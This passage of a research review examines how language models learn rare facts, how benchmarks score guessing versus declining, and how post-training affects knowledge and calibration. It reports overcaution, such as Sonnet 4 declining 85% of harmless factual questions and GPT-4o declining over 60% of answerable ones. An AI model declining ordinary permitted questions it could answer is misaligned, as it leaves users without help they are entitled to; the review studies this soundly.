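The best-known evidence on rare facts comes from an older paper, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). Kandpal, Deng and colleagues searched the training text of open models for documents relevant to each question in two standard tests. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B on trivia questions rose from 25% with about 10 relevant documents to above 55% with 10,000. These counts are rough, because in a sample they checked by hand, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

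People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. To test cause and effect directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that originally had few.

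The deletions removed about 30% of the text and shortened training by the same proportion, which made the second model slightly worse in general. Comparing the models only on the affected questions does not correct for this. A third model trained after random deletions would have been a better control. Later experiments avoid the problem by adding invented facts to a fixed body of text. They confirm that exposure matters, but also show that the number of mentions is not enough to predict what a model will learn.

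Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with "junk" biographies of 100 million other people, few of whom appeared more than once. The junk made up seven-eighths of the tokens. The useful facts still appeared 100 times each, but the models' capacity for them fell by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, capacity was 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. Capacity did not fall when the junk repeatedly covered the same 1,000 people. Putting a special token before each useful biography, much as a web address might identify text from Wikipedia, reduced the drop in capacity at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

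Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, replaced the junk with ordinary web text and found sharp thresholds. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 25% of the tokens or less. Above 30%, its accuracy climbed steadily. At 20%, accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, even though each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. The model had enough capacity for the biographies, which contain roughly 15 million bits, since it could have held 140 million at 2 bits per parameter.

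Gu and colleagues explain this as competition. Training uses a network's limited capacity wherever it most improves the prediction of the whole text, and for a small network the patterns of web text are a better use of space than a rare fact. A fact is worth storing only if its frequency exceeds a threshold, which falls as the model grows:

threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

where M is the model's capacity, which they take to grow with its size, and α describes how quickly larger models improve at predicting web text. Their measurements gave an exponent of 1.15, against a predicted 1.28. At the measured value, a model ten times larger learns facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar relationship in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. Capacity therefore grows linearly when the text consists only of equally common facts, but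 in mixed text a whole group of facts can go from almost unknown to mostly known over a small range of model sizes.

In other experiments, models seem to need far fewer exposures to learn a fact. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) inserted biographies of 20,000 people into web text, each between 1 and 256 times. Their models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall rose mostly between about 10 and 100 exposures. Gu and colleagues found 3,000 exposures useless, but the difference largely disappears if we count exposures relative to the amount of text. Eight exposures in Lu and Zhang's billion tokens are 8 per billion, and 3,000 in Gu and colleagues' 512 billion are about 6 per billion. The models differed in size and the match is only approximate, but exposures per token seem to matter more than the total number.

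Lu and Zhang also found that average prediction error, the usual measure of training progress, can miss such losses. Training with 4-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic raised this error on web text by only about 2%, but models needed 1.5 times as many exposures to learn the same share of facts. Rare facts have little effect on the average, so two models with the same average error may differ in how many obscure facts they know.

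Kandpal and colleagues fitted a straight line to BLOOM's accuracy on rare questions against the logarithm of its size. They concluded that matching people, or a strong specialized system, would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times the size of BLOOM-176B, the largest model they fitted. (Their introduction gives 10¹⁵.) If the threshold relationship also held for BLOOM, a model would need about 7 × 10¹³ parameters, about 400 times as many as BLOOM-176B, to do as well with 10 relevant documents as BLOOM-176B does with 10,000. That is still far beyond any current model but much less than either estimate.

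Changing the training text may take fewer resources than enlarging the model. Gu and colleagues continued pretraining a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that included Wikipedia biographies. Adding condensed versions of the biographies, without increasing the biographies' overall share of the text, helped the model learn up to 20 times as many facts.

### Errors about facts in the training data

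If a model gets a fact wrong after training on it, it has failed either to store the fact or to recall it. To isolate such errors, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, trained models of 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters only on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database that records each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Each fact appeared once per pass through the data. The models then had to supply the object for a given subject and relation, and any object that the training data did not list for that pair counted as a hallucination.

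For a fixed set of facts, larger models and longer training both reduced the error rate. Models needed at least 20 passes over the facts to get close to the lowest error rate possible for their size. Developers at the time usually made only one or a few passes over web text. With more than six million facts, the largest model still got about 5% wrong after the longest training. Models with this error rate were about ten times larger than the compute-optimal size, the size that best predicts ordinary text for a given amount of computation. Adding facts raised the error rate at any given size and number of passes. More web text normally improves a model, though, probably in part because it repeats many facts.

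The 5% error rate applied when the models sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities. When they always gave the most likely answer, the rate fell to about 1.5%, but they listed fewer of the correct objects where there were several, such as a paper's authors. On facts missing from the training data, no model got its error rate below 50%, and long training eventually raised it.

Hron and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of each model to detect its hallucinations. The detectors' accuracy rose with model size, but accuracy is a poor measure when errors are rare. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate. They therefore preferred a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong answers that are flagged). The larger a model was and the longer it had trained, the harder its remaining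 errors were to detect by this measure.

Part of that decline may come from the measure. Hron and colleagues state that the measure does not depend on how common errors are, but precision does depend on this. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. If half of a model's answers are wrong, 89% of the alarms are justified. If only 5% of the answers are wrong, 30% of the alarms are justified, although the detector is just as good at telling right from wrong. The decline therefore does not establish that larger models' errors are harder to recognize one by one. The false alarms would still be a nuisance to anyone using the detector, and a model that declined to answer whenever such a detector raised an alarm would also withhold many correct answers.

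### From small base models to chatbots

Most of these models have fewer than 2 billion parameters. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted biographies, book passages and test questions up to 256 times each. The models memorized a text less well when the same number of copies appeared in the larger body of web text, so relative frequency matters at this size too. In further runs at 1 billion parameters, models could forget text that stopped appearing partway through training. Lu and colleagues had found an extreme case, in which a model that had memorized 76% of a set of book authors retained none after training on company longitudes. Even the larger training set in *Hubble*, at 500 billion tokens, is only a thirtieth the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3.

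Artificial facts are also harder to guess than real ones. Lu and colleagues' models could sometimes predict the longitude of a company that was not in their training data, because its name included a region. The number of questions about real facts that a model can answer may therefore exceed the number of facts it has stored.

None of the experiments used RLHF, so they cannot show whether it adds knowledge, hides it or changes how often a model declines to answer. The closest evidence is a fine-tuning test in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained models to answer questions about half of the invented people and tested them on the other half. When pretraining had described each person in varied wording, the models could answer questions about nearly all the facts they had memorized. Allen-Zhu and Li had found earlier that models that saw only one wording of each person's biography could complete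 the original text but answer almost no questions about it. Fine-tuning on some people could therefore make facts about others available, but only if pretraining had stored those facts in a usable form.

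## Surveys of released models: what they know and how often they guess

Most released chatbots are much larger than the models in those experiments, and their developers have trained them to hold a conversation and sometimes decline to answer. Several groups have put the same questions to dozens of these chatbots and found that size predicts fairly well how many facts a model can state, but poorly how often it guesses when it does not know.

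### Accuracy and size

Li tested 201 models from 27 developers on the 1,400 questions of Incompressible Knowledge Probes. Li first sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity by giving them to six "landmark" models. The smallest was Qwen 2.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, and the most capable was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size Google has not disclosed. A question belongs in the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second does not. One first-tier question asks for the capital of Norway, and one in the third tier asks when Hunan Normal University was founded. No landmark could answer the seventh-tier questions, such as which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa river in northern Russia flows into.

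Li averaged each model's scores on the seven tiers and fitted a line to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. With N as the number of parameters in billions,

accuracy (%) ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀ N

The line predicts an accuracy of 40% for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for one with 100 billion and 72% for one with a trillion. It accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910), but individual models still deviate from it. When Li estimates a model's size from its accuracy, the 90% range is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which corresponds to about 8 points of accuracy.

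Two of Li's choices probably make the fit look better. Li dropped the questions that a smaller landmark model got right and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of the candidates, so the remaining questions partly favour larger models by design. Li also excluded from the 93 models some that declined unusually often or seemed damaged by post-training. In a set of 100 open-weight models that Li used for another test, R² was 0.815. The relationship does not depend entirely on Li's questions, though. SimpleQA's questions were not filtered this way, and developers' published SimpleQA scores for ten open-weight models give an R² of 0.904.

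For the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicts scores with an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.41 for the number of parameters active for each token. This may be partly because the active counts span a narrower range, which tends to lower R². Still, a mixture-of-experts model scores only 2 to 4 points higher than an ordinary model with the same total, so the experts not used for a given token seem to store facts too. This agrees with the controlled measurements of bits per parameter.

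Accuracy on Li's questions also depended on which fact was asked for. For 39 well-known institutions and places, each with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right founding year 47%. For the most obscure group, the figures were 30% and 26%. Li's explanation is that thousands of pages may name a famous bridge while few give the year it opened. If so, a model must see enough mentions of the fact itself, and the fame of its subject helps only a little, as the experiments with invented biographies would suggest.

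### Newer models of the same size

To test whether better training methods help models of a given size store more facts, Li added release date to the fitted line for 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. For models of the same size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

Li compares this with the "Densing Law", a proposed rule that the number of parameters needed for a given level of capability halves every three and a half months. If the rule held for facts, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month, far above the top of the interval. Models of a fixed size did improve by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test that depends heavily on reasoning. On SimpleQA they improved by 0.03 points a month, although only ten models had published scores on that test.

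The result supports the distinction between storing facts and reasoning, but it does not rule out some progress, because the top of the confidence interval is a gain of 4 points a year. Newer models may also decline to answer more often. Li's accuracy measure counts a declined question as a failure, so this could have hidden some growth in knowledge.

### How to score a wrong answer

The first version of Li's paper scored guesses differently, subtracting a point for each wrong answer. Li then used the fitted line in reverse to estimate the sizes of models from their scores when developers had not disclosed them. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 9.7 trillion parameters. These estimates were the paper's most widely repeated numbers, and they depended on the penalty for wrong answers.

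Two outside readers then reran the code and found that it raised every negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it didn't. Suppose a small model answers every question in a tier and gets 10% right. With the penalty it should score 10 − 90 = −80, but the code gave it zero, the same as a model that declined everything. This raised the scores of the small models that guessed most, which made the line flatter. On a flatter line, the same increase in accuracy corresponds to a larger increase in size, so the size estimates for the best models grew. The readers also judged about 9% of the questions to be ambiguous or to have wrong reference answers, for instance because two researchers had the same name.

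In the revised version, Li credits the two readers, removes 89 faulty questions and drops the penalty, so wrong and declined answers both score zero. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li also reports estimates using penalties from zero to two points, with and without raising negative scores to zero. These range from just under 1 trillion to 4.9 trillion.

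The size estimates are therefore too unstable to rely on. The relationship they came from is more stable, with R² between 0.72 and 0.94 under all these rules, and the flat trend over time held in every variation the readers tried. The first version reported that every model scored close to zero on the seventh tier, but only because the penalties for wrong answers cancelled out the right ones. Without a penalty, the median model gets about 8% of that tier right and the best get 22% to 28%, some of it by luck.

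### Caution that looks like ignorance

Scoring without a penalty makes cautious models seem to know less. Among Anthropic's Claude Opus models, for example, accuracy fell from 73.5% for version 4.6 to 67.6% for 4.7 and 61.9% for 4.8. The fitted line would put version 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters and version 4.8 at about 236 billion. Li does not believe the models shrank, and attributes most of the fall to the later versions declining to answer more often.

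Li's clearest example is from the Claude Sonnet line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On fifth-tier questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 15% of the time and Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the time. Li calls this a "silent tax" of safety tuning. But the questions are about founding dates and research fields, so the declined answers are mostly abstentions, which a policy on dangerous requests would not explain.

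Li claims only that if Sonnet 4 knows at least as much as its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then most of the gap comes from declining to answer. Li did not measure whether Sonnet 4 does know as much. GPT-5-mini gained only 5.8 points on SimpleQA when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, so a model that declines often may know little more than its answers show. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not have scored 72.6% by luck, and it would be odd for its successor to have lost so many facts.

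A newer version may also be built on a different underlying model. Li looked at rare facts that two models both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Models that share the same weights usually do so on 30% to 55% of such questions, while models from different developers almost never do. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 gave different wrong answers to all 15 questions they both missed. The sample is small, but the result suggests that Anthropic retrained the model or changed it a great deal. If so, some of the fall in accuracy could be a real difference in knowledge.

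Post-training can also seem to make a model perform like a larger one. Nemotron-70B, which NVIDIA built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, scores as well as the fitted line predicts for a model of about 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size. Li's explanation is NVIDIA's heavy use of RLHF. But Meta's own versions, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, also score like models 3.5 to 4.2 times their size. On the fitted line, the gap between them and Nemotron corresponds to only about 4 or 5 points of accuracy. NVIDIA's training may account for that gap, perhaps by making the model answer more often. The rest of the surplus was already present in the Llama models, so it more likely comes from how Meta trained them.

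### How often models guess

AA-Omniscience, the test by Jackson and colleagues, measures caution as well as knowledge. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An AI agent based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources, and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. To answer one of them, a model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

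At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Model, November 2025 | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
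| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 knew the most by this measure, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score because it guessed less. Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed the least and knew less than half as much as the others. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth, but even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

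Scores then rose quickly. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best net score on the original questions, 44, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy, 67%, according to the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues maintain. If Li is right that the amount a model of a given size knows hardly changes, these models may be larger than their predecessors, but outsiders can't check because neither company publishes parameter counts.

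Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company where Jackson and colleagues work, replaced the test in October 2026 because many of the questions had become easy for models. The new version has 3,000 questions, and a model answers each one once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on it than on the old version, so results from the two are not comparable. Training on the published questions does not seem to be a problem, since scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

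As of early December 2026, the leader on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is Claude Fable 5.2, which is also the most knowledgeable model in the survey, with an accuracy of 79%. Its net score, which is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, is therefore about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

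Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) adds that this is the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Carbon's accuracy must therefore be between 45% and about 66%, because a higher accuracy would have put its net score in the top three. This means it answers only about 2% of all questions wrongly, and declines or partly answers between a third and just over half.

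Which of the two models is better depends on the penalty for an error. With a penalty of one point, Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher. With a penalty of nine points, it would score −29 and Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least 24, though a model told about the larger penalty might answer fewer questions.

LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. The even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the older version of the test, at 1%. Such small models cannot hold many of the facts tested, so they must be declining to answer most of the questions. If a model got 5% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 8%, it would answer another 7.6% wrongly, and its net score would be just below zero.

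The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, which matters when comparing models of different sizes. Each model's rate covers a different set of questions, and a model that knows more has only the hardest ones left. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, it would make the same number of errors, but its rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

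This affects rankings because Artificial Analysis includes both measures in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and 100% minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. The model in the example would gain 0.10 points for its accuracy and lose about 0.14 for its hallucination rate, so learning the extra facts would lower its overall score. Still, the index rewards models for declining to answer, which most influential tests don't do.

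Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy among open-weight models rose clearly with size at launch, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. In their example, Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than versions of Kimi K2 with more than twice as many parameters, because it guessed less.

Li found even larger differences on the three hardest tiers. Hallucination rates were 98% to 99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but 3% to 4% for the smallest GPT-5 models. Google's smaller Gemma models had rates of 89% to 97%, and Claude models averaged 11%. Li calls the rate a "vendor signature", but the drop between OpenAI's generations shows that a developer can change it greatly.

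The rate also depends on the questions and the instructions. In Kalai and colleagues' test with no added instructions, GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA work out to a hallucination rate of 25%, several times what Li found. About 43% of the questions in Li's hardest tiers ask about a computer scientist and tell the model to say so if it does not know the person. The type of answer also matters. Models gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of Li's questions about founding years, but to fewer than 1% of those about capitals. Almost any year sounds plausible as a founding date, and capitals are also much better known.

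### Whether models decline the right questions

A model can make fewer errors by declining questions at random, so a low hallucination rate does not show that it can tell what it knows. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of this ability, the Refusal Index. Like Li, they use "refusal" to mean abstention. The index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting that question wrong if it has to answer. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two probabilities are unrelated.

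Measuring these probabilities directly would mean asking each question many times. Pan and colleagues instead run the test in two passes:

1. The model may answer or decline each question.
2. The model must answer the questions that it declined.

Every question then falls into one of four groups, according to whether the model declined it at first and whether its eventual answer was right. Pan and colleagues assume that two hidden quantities, a tendency to decline and a tendency to be wrong, are jointly normal, and that the model declines or errs when the corresponding one passes a threshold. They find the correlation ρ that best fits the sizes of the four groups and use the formula (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2) to convert it to a rank correlation.

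Suppose a model declines 500 of 1,000 questions and would get 500 wrong if it answered them all. If it declines at random, it would get about 250 of the declined questions wrong, and the index is 0. If it would get 350 of them wrong, ρ is about 0.59 and the index is about 0.57. If it would get all 500 wrong, the index is 1.

On questions drawn from Wikipedia, five open-weight models scored between 0.36 and 0.54. They were far better than chance at declining the right questions, but they still declined many they could have answered and attempted many they could not.

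Pan and colleagues also used four system prompts that encouraged declining to different degrees. On average across five models, the standard deviation across the prompts was 39% of the mean for the share of declined questions, 22% for the F-score that SimpleQA uses, and 9% for the Refusal Index. A prompt can therefore make a model more cautious without making it much better at choosing when to be cautious. Gemma 3 12B was a partial exception, at 23% for the Refusal Index.

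Across all 16 models, Pan and colleagues found no strong link between the index and the number of parameters. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index. Model family was the best predictor. Claude models and most Qwen models did better than their accuracy would suggest, while Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models did worse. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each family has so few models and several sizes are undisclosed, but it fits the view that a developer's training methods matter more than scale here.

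The Refusal Index is stable under different prompts, but its rankings of models are also less consistent than that stability might suggest. Pan and colleagues ranked models under eight test conditions and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where random rankings would score 0.25 and identical ones 1. The Refusal Index scored 0.47 and the F-score 0.90. They argue that the F-score's consistency comes mostly from accuracy and the number of declined questions. When they removed both influences, the index scored 0.49 and the F-score 0.39. Even so, a model that judges its knowledge well on one set of questions will not necessarily do so on another.

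The second pass could settle a question that Li left open, which is whether Sonnet 4 knew the answers to the questions it declined. Correct answers when it had to respond would mean that it did, while mostly wrong answers would mean that its caution was justified.

### Declining when the documents are flawed

A chatbot that searches the web or a company's files has to judge the documents it retrieves as well as its own memory. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) test this by taking questions that come with a source text and damaging either the question or the text, using 176 kinds of change. Some make the text contradict itself, for example by giving a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. Others remove a necessary detail or build a false assumption into the question. As in AbstentionBench, the model should often decline to answer, however much it knows.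 A third of the kinds of change are mild, and the model should answer despite them.

Leading models could answer all the original questions, so failures on the altered versions should come from the alterations. Muhamed and colleagues used language models to make and check the changes. An expert reviewed 180 examples from each of the two sets and approved 93% and 88% of them, respectively.

On questions with a single source text, Claude 4 Sonnet did best, declining correctly in 73.0% of the cases where it should have. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. To be counted as correct, a model must also pick the right reason for declining from a list. GPT-4o failed to decline in only 4.3% of the single-document cases where it should have, but it often gave the wrong reason, and it also declined more than 60% of the questions it should have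 answered. Models that missed fewer cases where they should have declined tended to decline more questions they should have answered (correlation −0.78). Much of the difference between models therefore comes from how cautious they are, as it did on factual questions.

The effect of size on how often models correctly declined to answer varied by family. In the OLMo 2 family, this rate rose from 5.1% at 1 billion parameters to 19.3% at 32 billion. In Llama 3.1, the rate roughly tripled between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions, although the larger model answered slightly fewer answerable questions correctly. Among Qwen 1.5 models, the rate stayed below 17% at every size, even though correct answers rose from 13.0% to 56.1% between 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that the ability to answer and the ability to decline develop separately as models grow.

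They also tested OLMo 2 models before and after DPO. At every size, the DPO version correctly declined to answer more often than the version with only supervised fine-tuning. The largest gain was at 7 billion parameters, where correct refusals increased 3.4-fold. That was also the only size at which the DPO version answered fewer good questions correctly, so part of the gain may be a general increase in caution. At the other sizes, the DPO version improved at both declining and answering correctly, which more caution alone would not explain.

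### Why these surveys cannot isolate RLHF

Only the OLMo 2 comparison holds the base model fixed and changes a single training stage, DPO, using one developer's data. In every other comparison, the models differ in several ways at once.

The most obvious difference is training data. Developers often train larger models on more text, so the 15.9 points that Li found for each tenfold increase in parameters may include some of the effect of extra data. The controlled experiments suggest that size itself matters, but Li's line cannot show how much of the slope is due to size. Developers also choose different mixtures of text. A model trained on more legal documents will know more case law than another of the same size, and will need to decline fewer questions about it.

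The sizes of the leading closed models are mostly secret. Li estimates them from how much the models know, so using those estimates to show that larger models know more would be circular.

Many recent models can also reason at length before answering, and users can often choose how much. Li compared 30 models with and without this reasoning and found an average gain of 2.3 points. The effect on individual models ranged from a gain of 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 11.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li attributes that loss largely to more frequent declining. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 has the top three results, at different levels of effort, with accuracy between 77% and 79%. On RefusalBench, allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning changed its rate of correct declining by less than one point. A comparison between two companies' models may therefore partly reflect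 the settings the testers chose.

A product sold under one model name may use more than one model. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 with a "default fallback", and an earlier entry listed Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Claude Fable 5. This suggests a second model handles some requests.

These problems apply to Li's explanation for why some newer models score lower than older ones. Li names "RLHF conservatism" as one of two causes, but a developer could also produce the same caution by including examples of "I don't know" in supervised fine-tuning, penalizing wrong answers in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or changing the reasoning that comes before an answer. The hallucination rate fell from at least 98% in GPT-4.1 mini to 3% or 4% in the smallest GPT-5 models, so caution can change a lot between generations. But OpenAI may have changed the base model, the data and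 every later training stage in between, and the survey results can't show which change was responsible. Attributing the difference to RLHF would require testing the checkpoints from just before and just after that stage on the same questions with the same prompt.

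## The same model before and after post-training: knowledge and calibration

A chatbot and its base model share their pretraining, so if the chatbot misses facts that the base model can produce, the cause must be either later training or the way the two were tested. Comparisons of the two have found little loss of factual knowledge but a much larger change in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

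### The alignment tax

The concern that RLHF costs a model some of its abilities goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that RLHF lowered scores on several standard tests, and they called this cost an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing RLHF updates with ordinary next-token training on pretraining text. These are the results for the largest models, with a few worked examples in the prompt:

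| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its usual value on their smallest model, and the scores still did not fully recover. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the model with its starting point only on the prompts used for RLHF, and few of those resemble the tests.

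The alignment tax is weak evidence that RLHF erases knowledge, because none of the four tests measures recall of facts. SQuAD and DROP supply the passage that contains the answer, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, come closer to isolating the effect of RLHF, because their Anthropic models had no SFT stage on written answers. Averaged over seven tests, RLHF lowered the scores of small models. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters outscored their base versions when the prompt contained no examples and matched them when it did. RLHF did not improve the larger models' scores on TriviaQA, the only one of the seven tests that asks for facts without offering options or a context to continue. Their gains elsewhere therefore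 probably came from handling the tests better rather than from knowing more.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base and post-trained models on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam performance came mainly from pretraining.

### Factual scores after each stage

Later work confirms that multiple-choice scores rarely fall. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on 1,140 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. OLMo 2 scored 56% as a base model, 56% after SFT, 58% after DPO and 57% after the final stage. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64% as a base model, and Tülu 3, which starts from it, scored 63%, 63% and 64% after its three post-training stages. With that many questions, each score has a margin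 of error of about 3 points, so these changes could all be noise.

MMLU partly tests reasoning. PopQA is a better test of recall because it asks short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), both from open projects, report results on both tests after every stage of post-training. Olmo 3 comes in a "Think" version, which reasons at length before answering, and an "Instruct" version, which does not.

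| Model | MMLU after SFT | DPO | RL | PopQA after SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
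| Olmo 3 32B Think | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |

Tülu 3's PopQA score depends far more on model size than on DPO or RLVR. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 17 points, while neither training stage changes the score by more than 2.3 points.

The Olmo 3 scores change more. DPO raised PopQA by about 4 to 5 points in all four versions, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 1 to 7. Repeated runs of PopQA typically differ by less than 0.2 points, so these changes are not noise. DPO probably made the models better at stating facts they had already stored, rather than teaching them that many obscure facts. Its data for the Think models consist of 200,000 prompts, largely about mathematics, coding, science and general chat, each with a good response from a large Qwen model and a bad one from a tiny Qwen model.

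The fall after reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. That stage rewards mathematics, code, following precise instructions and general chat, and it uses a language model as the judge for some prompts, so it is not purely RLVR. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that it also has no KL penalty. When Ettinger and colleagues continued this stage for three times as many steps on the 32B Think model, scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose by 4 to 6 points and PopQA fell by one more point. The model may have lost some facts or become worse at producing them in this test.

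The test format can have a large effect on scores. NVIDIA's Nemotron 70B seemed to know more than the Llama models in Li's survey, but in Lambert and colleagues' tests it scored 36.4 on PopQA, ten points below the Llama model that NVIDIA built it from. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores in their comparison to models that repeated themselves or failed to copy the format of the examples in the prompt.

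Gains on multiple-choice tests are also unreliable evidence of new knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to the 7B Think model both with and without earlier DPO training. Its MMLU score rose by about 3 points either way, although the reinforcement learning rewarded reasoning and instruction-following, not factual recall. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, shows a similar pattern on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. The score rose only from 50.4 to 50.7 during SFT, then to 57.3 after a preference-training stage that also raised the model's AIME score from 53 to 70.

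### Calibration before and after

If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 70 answers with 95% confidence and gets 56 of them right, which is 80%. It gives 30 more with 55% confidence and gets 15 right, which is 50%. Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.12.

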